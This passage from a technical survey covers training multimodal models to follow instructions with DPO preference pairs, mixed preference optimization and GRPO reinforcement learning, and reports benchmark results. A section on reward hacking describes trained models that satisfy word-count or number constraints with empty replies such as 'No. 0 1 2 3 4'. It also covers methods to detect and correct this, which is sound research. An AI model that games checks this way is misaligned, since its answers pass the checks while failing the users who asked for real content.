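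$$\Delta(y) = \log P_{\text{new}}(y) - \log P_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Here *y* is an answer to a given request, and the request includes any image supplied with it. The model in training assigns *y* probability *P_new*, the reference model assigns it *P_old*, and Δ(*y*) is log(*P_new*/*P_old*). For the model that best meets the training objective, the reward of an answer equals *β*Δ(*y*) plus a term that depends only on the request, where *β* sets how strongly training discourages moving away from the reference model.

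They also assume that the chance of somebody preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Since both answers belong to the same request, the extra term cancels out. With *y_w* as the better answer and *y_l* as the worse one, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big)$$

where *m* is the margin between the two rewards and *σ(m)* = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns it into a probability.

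Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowered that of the worse one by 3. The better answer is now about seven times as probable as before, and the worse one about a twentieth as probable. The margin *m* is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so *σ*(*m*) is about 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69. A pair's influence on the next update is proportional to 1 − *σ*(*m*), here 0.38, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

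Changes of −1 for the better answer and −6 for the worse one would give the same margin and loss, although the better answer would have become less probable. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that the worse answers dominate the loss and often hold back learning of the better ones. A model could learn to avoid rambling captions in this way without becoming more likely to write one of 20 to 30 words.

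### Making the worse answer

For constraints, the better answer can come from an SFT set that developers have already filtered. The worse answer is harder to get, but a model can produce one if it receives the request without its constraints. The earlier request about the chefs set a word range and a capitalization rule, and banned any mention of gender or utensils. If a model receives only "What are the chefs doing?", it may well write 70 words about a man with a knife. That answer suits the photograph but breaks the full request, so it can serve as the worse half of the pair.

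Ding and colleagues built the 23,000 pairs of MM-IFDPO-23k on this idea. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the worse answers after they had removed a third, two thirds or all of the constraints from its prompt. In a fourth version, it received every constraint but no image. (Their appendix says that the final set drops a third of the constraints. Their main results match the version that drops all of them.)

Removing only some constraints can produce a pair with little contrast, because the model may still satisfy a removed constraint by chance. For example, a short answer may stay under 30 words even when the prompt no longer sets that limit. He et al. removed image-grounded constraints to build VC-IFDPO-10k, then had two annotators compare the answers in 200 of its pairs. Both annotators preferred the intended answer in 80% of them.

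VC-IFDPO-10k also contains pairs for which He and colleagues edit the image. They find the objects that an instruction mentions, mask or alter them, and have a model answer from the edited image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, cut a good answer in half and have the model finish it without the image, so the two answers differ only where the model had to guess. Other researchers keep the answer fixed and swap the image, as *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes. The model learns to give the answer a higher probability with the right image than with the wrong one.

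*VCIFBench* supplies the most targeted preference pairs. Its training set has 540 video instructions with two pairs each. In one pair, MiniCPM-o-4.5 wrote the worse answer without seeing the constraints. In the other, it rewrote the better answer to break one constraint, changing as little else as possible. Some of these rewrites changed the wording without breaking a constraint, and people corrected them.

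### What the pairs achieved

The table compares DPO with SFT on the same preferred answers. The first three models were trained on data from Ding and colleagues, and the last two on data from He and colleagues. Each IFEval score is the average of two figures: the share of constraints met and the share of prompts for which every constraint was met.

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
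| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-IFEval | 42.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| | MIA-Bench | 80.5 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 47.4 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | MM-IFEval | 39.7 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| | MIA-Bench | 83.3 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MM-IFEval | 60.8 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VC-IFEval | 57.3 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
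| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | VC-IFEval | 50.1 | 53.3 | 60.2 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 51.8 | 53.3 | 54.0 |

On MM-IFEval, DPO and SFT both lifted Qwen2-VL-7B slightly above Qwen2-VL-72B, a model ten times its size that scored 50.8 without extra training. The two methods tied on this benchmark for both of the older models. DPO's large lead over SFT is on the text-only test.

Training on the small, carefully made set of preference pairs from *VCIFBench* raised the share of video instructions that Qwen3-VL-8B passed from 27.1% to 33.0%, and MiniCPM-o-4.5's share from 29.4% to 36.9%. The two models passed 18 and 23 more instructions, respectively, out of 306. The smaller gain alone could be due to chance, but both models also met more constraints in every category. Each training run took about two hours. Training reduced MiniCPM-o-4.5's gap with Gemini 3 Pro on this test by almost a third, from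 23.5 points to 16.

The gains were much smaller on other tests. On MM-IFEval, Qwen3-VL-8B rose by 1.6 points and MiniCPM-o-4.5 by 2.2. The instructions for training and for the video test came from the same pipeline, and the preferred answers in training had to pass the same checks that score the test. Some of the improvement on video may therefore come from familiarity with the kinds of requests that pipeline produces. *VCIFBench* has no SFT run for comparison.

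### Which worse answers help most

Both image studies varied how they made the worse answers. The first two columns of scores average MM-IFEval, MIA-Bench and IFEval.

| Worse answer written with | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VC-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 56.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| A third of the constraints removed | 65.8 | 67.3 | 64.4 |
| Two thirds removed | 65.9 | 68.4 | 67.3 |
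| All removed | 66.7 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| All constraints, no image | 63.4 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| Half with edited images, half with none | – | – | 60.6 |

Removing all the constraints worked best in each column, and removing the image worked worst. Ding and colleagues suggest that a wider difference between the two answers gives a clearer signal. The trend is weak on MM-IFEval, where Qwen2-VL-7B scored 51.5, 51.2 and 52.2 as more constraints were removed, and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B did best with only a third removed. Scores on image-grounded constraints rose more, from 64.4 to 68.8.

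The weak result from removing images is surprising on VC-IFEval, because half of that score measures whether the image improved the answer. A likely reason is that the prompt for the worse answer still contained every constraint. The pair therefore contrasts a faithful description with an invented one, and the model probably learns less from it about following instructions. He et al. conclude that editing images works better than removing them, but the difference is 1.3 points on 300 questions, and half of the pairs in the "edited" run had no image.

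Training on the main data set, which combines removed constraints with edited images, gave a score of 66.1. The version that only removed constraints scored 2.7 points higher. Anyone making pairs of this kind could start by only removing constraints, which takes less work, and add edited images only if they improve the score.

### Do the negative examples explain the advantage over SFT?

Ding and colleagues give two reasons for DPO's better results. They consider the worse answers essential for teaching a model to respect constraints, and they think the pull toward the reference model preserves the trained model's other skills.

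Their own scores are evidence against the first reason. On the output constraints of MM-IFEval, SFT scored slightly higher than DPO with Qwen2-VL-7B (57.0 to 55.2) and with LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B (59.3 to 58.7). Zeng and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on both sets (65.7 to 65.0). The differences are small, but all three models learned output constraints just as well without the worse answers, so those answers are unlikely to be essential.

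He et al. offer better evidence that negative examples help. They compared DPO with SFT using the same preferred answers and the same learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. DPO scored higher on VC-IFEval by 3.1 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 6.9 with LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B. The 3.1-point lead could be chance, but the 6.9-point lead is harder to dismiss. Negative examples may matter more for constraints that depend on the image, where a fluent answer can seem right but misdescribe what is shown.

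The second reason is that SFT lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average on eight general visual tests from 72.3 to 70.7, whereas DPO left it almost unchanged at 72.4. But Ding and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher for SFT than for DPO, and that alone could explain the difference.

The other study used equal learning rates, so that objection does not apply to it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on four general tests fell by 0.9 points after SFT and rose by 0.1 after DPO. Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar pattern, with its perception score falling by 9 points after SFT and by 3 after DPO. In both image studies, though, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's general average rose after either kind of training, and slightly more after SFT. DPO seems to protect skills that SFT would damage, but SFT does not cause such losses in every model.

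It is still unclear whether DPO avoids the losses seen in SFT because of its pull toward the reference model. One could test this by running DPO with several values of *β*, and SFT with an added penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty prevented the losses in SFT, that would directly support the explanation by Ding and colleagues.

### A stronger writer, or a lesson in text formatting?

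The gains may instead come from using a stronger model to write the better answers. In MM-IFDPO-23k, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO wrote these and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the worse ones, so the model in training may simply learn to write more like InternVL and less like Qwen.

In the runs without images, the weaker model, Qwen2-VL-7B, received all the constraints, yet the pairs still produced about two thirds of the full gain (6.8 of 10.1 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 7.3 of 11.6 for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B). Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on hiding the constraints from the weaker model. This doesn't prove that general writing quality caused the gain, because the pairs still differed in how well the answers followed the constraints. The weaker model breaks many constraints even when it is given them, while the better answers had passed a filter.

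A fair test of preference tuning would have the same model write both answers in each pair. *CARL* (2026), a method for planning with language models, does this by having the model answer once with the constraints and once without them, and keeps the pair only if the first answer is valid. Repeating this with images would show how much of the gain from preference tuning remains when neither answer comes from a stronger model.

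He and colleagues used answers by Qwen2.5-VL-32B for both DPO and SFT, so training on a better model's answers also doesn't easily explain why DPO beat SFT in their study. With all constraints removed from the worse answers, DPO brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 68.8 on VC-IFEval, about level with Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 67.3.

Models trained on MM-IFDPO-23k may also learn mainly text formatting. Every request in the dataset has an image, yet the largest gains were on IFEval, which has none. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B improved by 18.4 points on IFEval but showed no gain on MM-IFEval's perception-level questions. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs, it gained 3.9 points on VC-IFEval, compared with 8.8 points from their own pairs. Their pairs added only 0.7 points on IFEval. What a model learns from DPO evidently depends on which requirements distinguish the two answers in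 each pair.

Part of the gain on IFEval might come from recovering skills that the language backbone lost in visual training. Testing the original Llama 3 backbone on the same prompts would show whether LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's score of 69.1 exceeds the backbone's score before that training.

### Why a newer model gained so little

Preference tuning on MM-IFDPO-23k raised Qwen2-VL-7B's MM-IFEval score by 10 points in 2025 and Qwen3.5-4B's by 0.9 points in 2026. The newer model gained 2.3 points on output constraints and lost 3 points, or three questions out of 100, on perception.

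Both answers in each pair came from older models. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the worse answers. Before extra training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 20 points higher than that model on output constraints, so it may rarely make the mistakes those answers contain. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both answers from the reference model where possible, so that the model trains on answers it might actually give. Generating new worse answers with Qwen3.5-4B itself would be easy and would test this explanation.

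Existing results don't settle how much it matters which model generates the worse answers. MiniCPM-o-4.5 generated those for *VCIFBench* and gained slightly more from training on the data than Qwen3-VL-8B did. But Qwen2-VL-7B generated those for MM-IFDPO-23k and gained less than LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B did.

### Mixed preference optimization and other methods

Wang, Chen and colleagues found that DPO on a very large set of pairs could make a model repeat itself and reason poorly. For the open InternVL models, they therefore developed mixed preference optimization (MPO), which adds two further losses:

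$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each loss counts. *L_quality* applies to each answer separately, pushing the reward of better answers above a running average and that of worse answers below it. *L_SFT* is the SFT loss on the better answer, divided by its length. These two losses discourage the model from making both answers less probable.

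MPO was meant to improve reasoning, but Wang and colleagues also report text-only IFEval scores. InternVL2-8B scored 52.3 before training, 53.6 after SFT on the better answers and 56.4 after MPO. They attribute the gain to their treatment of format errors. In questions with a known solution, the model had to put its result after the words "Final Answer:", and responses without a clear final answer went into the worse group. Models from the InternVL2 series generated both the better and worse answers, so this result depends less on a stronger model's responses than the result from Ding and colleagues does. The lead over SFT is under 3 points, and it can't be attributed to the negative examples alone because MPO also adds two other losses.

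Most other results for such methods measure general ability. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that MPO raised the average on seven reasoning tests by 0.5 to 4.5 points, depending on model size. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) compares several methods for improving multimodal answers in general. With a 2-billion-parameter model, a variant called MM-DPO scored lower than plain DPO. Neither result shows whether a model keeps to a word limit.

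Developers of text models disagree about whether preference tuning suits exact requirements. *STAIF* (2026) argues that preference methods give too weak a signal for constraints with a definite test, so it uses them only for subjective constraints and uses reinforcement learning for the rest. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, reports that DPO with manually built preference pairs worked for length control.

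The video results lend some support to each. Most of the format constraints in *VCIFBench*, such as valid JSON or a maximum number of sentences, can be checked definitively. DPO raised the share of format constraints met from 81.4% to 84.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 79.8% to 85.0% for MiniCPM-o-4.5. The models learned exact requirements from preference pairs, but both still broke about 15% of the format constraints, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

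## Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

SFT and DPO usually train a model on answers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the model writes new answers throughout training, and programs or judge models score them. Developers need a checker for every requirement instead of example answers, and the model learns whatever the checkers reward.

### One group of answers

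Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model randomly samples several answers to the same request. A program or a judge model checks each constraint, and an answer's reward is the share of constraints it meets. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

*VisPlay* (2025), a paper on self-improving multimodal models, defines the advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G* answers as

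$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \varepsilon}$$

where *r_i* is the answer's reward and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model writes four answers to the earlier request about the chefs, which has three constraints. The last two columns show what would happen if only a perfect answer earned a reward.

| Constraints met | Reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
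|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reward is the share of constraints met, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.24. The perfect answer becomes more probable, the worst one less probable, and the two average ones have no direct effect. The all-or-nothing reward is the same for a near miss as for a bad failure. If no answer in the group were perfect, the model would learn nothing from that reward, whereas with the share, an answer that met two constraints would still get a higher reward than one that met only one.

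To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. Let *ρ_i* be the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big)$$

With *δ* at 0.2, a good answer stops pulling on the model once it has become 20% more probable.

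When all the answers in a group score the same, each gets an advantage of zero. A model that answers an instruction perfectly 95% of the time will write only perfect answers in 81% of groups of four, so most of the computation used on easy instructions is wasted. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) addresses this in small text models partly by sampling each group at several temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), which makes groups with identical scores rarer.

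### Large gains on the home test, small ones elsewhere

*MM-IFEval-Pro* includes 13,547 training items with an average of three constraints each, all checked by programs. Some items also test content. For example, a box drawn around an object must overlap the correct box, and a number read from a chart must match the true value. Its developers trained two open models for 15 passes, sampling four answers per item in each pass, or about 813,000 answers and 2.4 million constraint checks per model.

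One request is for a humorous caption to a supermarket photo, in exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 Chinese characters each. InternVL3.5-8B wrote one long sentence before training and four short ones afterwards.

The last column below shows how much of the distance to a perfect score each model covered, with Qwen3-VL-8B first.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Distance to 100 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
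| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.7 → 89.3 | 64.6 → 87.6 | 50%, 65% |
| MM-IFEval | 58.7 → 61.7 | 47.1 → 50.1 | 7%, 6% |
| MIA-Bench | 84.9 → 86.5 | 82.1 → 84.6 | 11%, 14% |
| IFEval (text only) | 83.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 → 78.9 | 17%, 23% |
| Nine general visual tests | 66.8 → 67.2 | 63.7 → 63.4 | 1%, none |

Both models rose by 3 points on MM-IFEval, but InternVL3.5-8B's gain on the home test was more than twice as large as Qwen3-VL-8B's. For every point gained on the home test, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.29 points on MM-IFEval and InternVL3.5-8B gained 0.13. Much of what InternVL3.5-8B learned therefore helped little on MM-IFEval.

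The home test has new images and instructions, but its constraints are of the same types as those in the training set and are checked by the same kind of program. MM-IFEval also includes constraints such as tone and role-play, which the training set leaves out. Gains carried over best to IFEval, where programs check everything. A 3-point gain by one model on MM-IFEval's 400 questions could be luck, but both models improved on all three outside tests of instruction following, so some of the skill carries over.

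The improvement on MM-IFEval came from output constraints, where both models gained about 4 points. On perception, Qwen3-VL-8B answered one more question out of 100 correctly, and InternVL3.5-8B one fewer. The images with competing printed instructions contributed little to the total, since Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 88.4 on the home test when trained without them.

Neither model lost its ability to read text in images. Their OCRBench scores changed by at most 0.2 points, whereas SFT on constraints had lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by almost 5. The models and data differ, and the learning rate here was very low, so the smaller change can't be attributed to the method alone.

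The contrast is even sharper in a text-only study. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to draft documents from an outline, with separate constraints for individual sections. The model's score rose from 42.3 to 82.2 on their own test, but by no more than 1.1 points on four tests by other groups. A developer who reported only their own test could present the result of either study as a breakthrough.

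### VISA with reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues also used VISA's data for reinforcement learning, with eight answers per request. Each constraint already had a program or a judge model to check it, so the checks that had filtered the data could also supply the reward.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Output constraints | Perception | MM-IFEval overall | Seven general visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
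| Before | 62.7 | 55 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| SFT on VISA | 67.2 | 54 | 63.9 | 71.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on VISA | 66.9 | 59 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

The overall gain of 4.1 points is larger than any that Zeng and colleagues report for this model with SFT or DPO. But reinforcement learning was no better than SFT on output constraints. Its one-point overall lead comes from five more correct answers to the 100 perception questions, which could be due to chance.

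The general tests make the difference in perception more believable. Reinforcement learning raised the score on all seven, while SFT lowered it on two, including HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination. Over half of the rise in the average came from MathVista, a visual mathematics test, where the score went from 78.8 to 87.9.

VISA's judge models also check claims about the picture, such as colors and positions, so the model can earn some of its reward by describing the image correctly. That may be why its perception score rose by 4 points, while the scores of the two models trained on *MM-IFEval-Pro* barely changed. Harder examples might have helped more, because Qwen3.5-4B could already meet every constraint in most of VISA's examples. For many of these, all eight of its answers were probably perfect, so it would have learned nothing from them.

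### Is it the checker or the model's own answers?

Open developers already use this kind of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for text instructions about format, length and structured output. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) extends such rewards to multimodal tasks, including instruction following. Where rules cannot score a response, Qwen3 judges general tasks and Qwen2.5-VL judges tasks that depend on the image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Qwen3-VL-8B had also been trained with reinforcement learning on instruction following before the *MM-IFEval-Pro* experiment.

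Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 1.5 with reinforcement learning on 349,300 prompts, of which 80,000 have checkable constraints and another 50,000 are vision tasks. They compared several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter model from the same SFT checkpoint. Multi-IF is a multi-turn, multilingual text test.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on stored answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
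| DPO on the model's own new answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO on own answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

In the third row, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge model rated how helpful they were, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answers. This matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though no program checked any constraint. DPO on answers from other models left the IFEval score unchanged. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from training the model on its own answers. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks still did better on Multi-IF, and combining both methods worked best.

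IFEval somewhat overstates the performance of the runs with checks, because Xu and colleagues took some of their training constraints from it. All the scores in the table are for text. A similar comparison with images would show whether Qwen3.5-4B gained little from DPO on MM-IFDPO-23k because it trained on stored answers, which came from older models.

### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

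Suppose a user wants a photograph described in the present tense, in at most 50 words and without brand names. The answer "The photo shows things" meets all three constraints for any photograph. If every other answer in its group breaks a constraint, GRPO will make this answer more probable. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward is supposed to encourage.

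The Qwen3 and Qwen3-Omni reports say that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking. But a rule can check word counts exactly without checking whether the answer is good. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with constraints and answer quality separately on IFBench, a text test whose constraints programs can check. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation, and it passed by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Judges gave that answer 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

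Yoon and colleagues then trained three text models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints. They trained two of the models both with and without thinking, which made five set-ups in total. The reward was again the share of constraints met. The average share of prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell in all five set-ups, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10.

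Part of such a drop could come from following the constraints, since depth raises the judge's score and a 20-word answer can't have much. But quality also fell by 1.3 points where the model had met the same constraints both before and after training, so the constraints can't explain that drop. Quality fell by 2.1 points where training had turned a failure into a pass.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same problem in a different text model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a set of checkable constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released, and the model's IFBench score rose by 16 points. But the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 after longer training. Some answers contained little more than the required words. The model's scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points on two tests that also grade content.

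Larger training mixes may not prevent this. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning that also covered other tasks. Each time, the later model met more constraints and wrote worse answers. Xu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 253 tokens per answer after reinforcement learning. A round of preference tuning raised this to 495 and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 25.9 to 59.4. Its scores on IFEval and Multi-IF changed by no more than a point.

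The *MM-IFEval-Pro* results show no sign of such a collapse. Both models improved on MIA-Bench, which gives many of its points for description. Still, a total score can rise by 2 points even if captions become shorter or duller. Comparing the length and quality of answers to the same requests before and after training would show whether this happened.

### Putting the task back into the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward the answer's content too. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a judge that checks whether a text answer does what the user intended, and gives no reward if it doesn't. Goldstein and colleagues instead require specific content in each section, so an answer with perfect formatting but no substance scores close to zero. They saw no collapse in answer length, and their model's scores on the two tests that also grade content rose slightly instead of falling.

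Yoon and colleagues propose a method without a judge, called CALIF. It removes the constraints from the request and measures how probable the answer is under a frozen copy of the original model. A string of five numbers is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation. With *r* as the share of constraints met and *ℓ* as the answer's average log-probability per token, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

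The limits come from two answers the model wrote before training, one with the constraints in the request (*ℓ_0*) and one without them (*ℓ_1*). The upper limit is necessary because repetitive text is highly probable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher probability, Qwen3-1.7B's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and filled with repeated phrases, and their quality halved.

CALIF kept average quality at 4.6 and raised the share of prompts passed to 34.6%. This was less than half the gain from plain rewards, but some of that larger gain came from answers that were not useful. On three tests that grade content as well as constraints, CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while plain rewards beat them in 14.

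Including a judge in the reward usually led to answers that were better by the judge's own criteria than CALIF's, but the judge has to score every answer during training. For image requests, a judge that sees the picture has another advantage, because CALIF might miss an invented description that is fluent and quite probable.

### Learning without looking

A reward for correct answers doesn't ensure that a model learns to use the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams. They trained other copies on the same problems with the diagrams either replaced by gray rectangles or removed. They then tested all copies with the real diagrams.

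| Training images | Accuracy with real test images (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
| Real diagrams | 41.3 | 23.8 |
| Gray rectangles | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| None | 31.2 | 13.7 |

Training without any visual information produced more than half of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with gray rectangles produced 78% of it. The pattern was the same on questions where the untrained model had already put its answer where the scoring program could find it, so the models had learned more than where to put their answers.

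A model's accuracy at reading plots can even fall when it trains on real images. In two longer runs that used real diagrams and also trained the vision encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose to about 44% and 45%. On a separate test, the model had to find a named point and read its coordinate in two versions of a plot with different answers, and the share of pairs it got right fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

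Ye and colleagues then built tasks that require looking at the image. In one, the model must give the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, and the question doesn't name the point. After 100 steps of training on such tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 87.5% of the new questions correctly, up from 42.5%. Training with gray rectangles in place of the images brought essentially no gain. When the training prompt contained a caption from which the model could work out the answer, alongside the image, the gain after 30 steps fell from 32 points to 12.

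Instructions with image-grounded constraints can allow the same shortcut. The conference room instruction from He and colleagues describes much of the picture, so rewarding answers to it would probably teach a model to paraphrase the instruction. An instruction to name the object nearest the door would require the model to use the image.

Ye and colleagues had the untrained model answer each task 16 times with the image and 16 times without it to measure how much the tasks depended on the image. Developers could screen their instructions in the same way before training. An instruction is useful if the model sometimes gets it right with the image and almost never without it. If the model always fails or always succeeds, all the answers in a group receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal.

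Such tasks can help even when they make up only part of the training set. Training on them alone raised the model's score for finding the right point by 33 points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary visual questions by 9. When they made up a third of the training set and ordinary questions made up the rest, the model gained 27.5 points and kept its accuracy on ordinary questions. The experiments used artificial plots with a single correct answer, so it remains to be tested whether the same mix would help a model follow image-grounded constraints on photographs.
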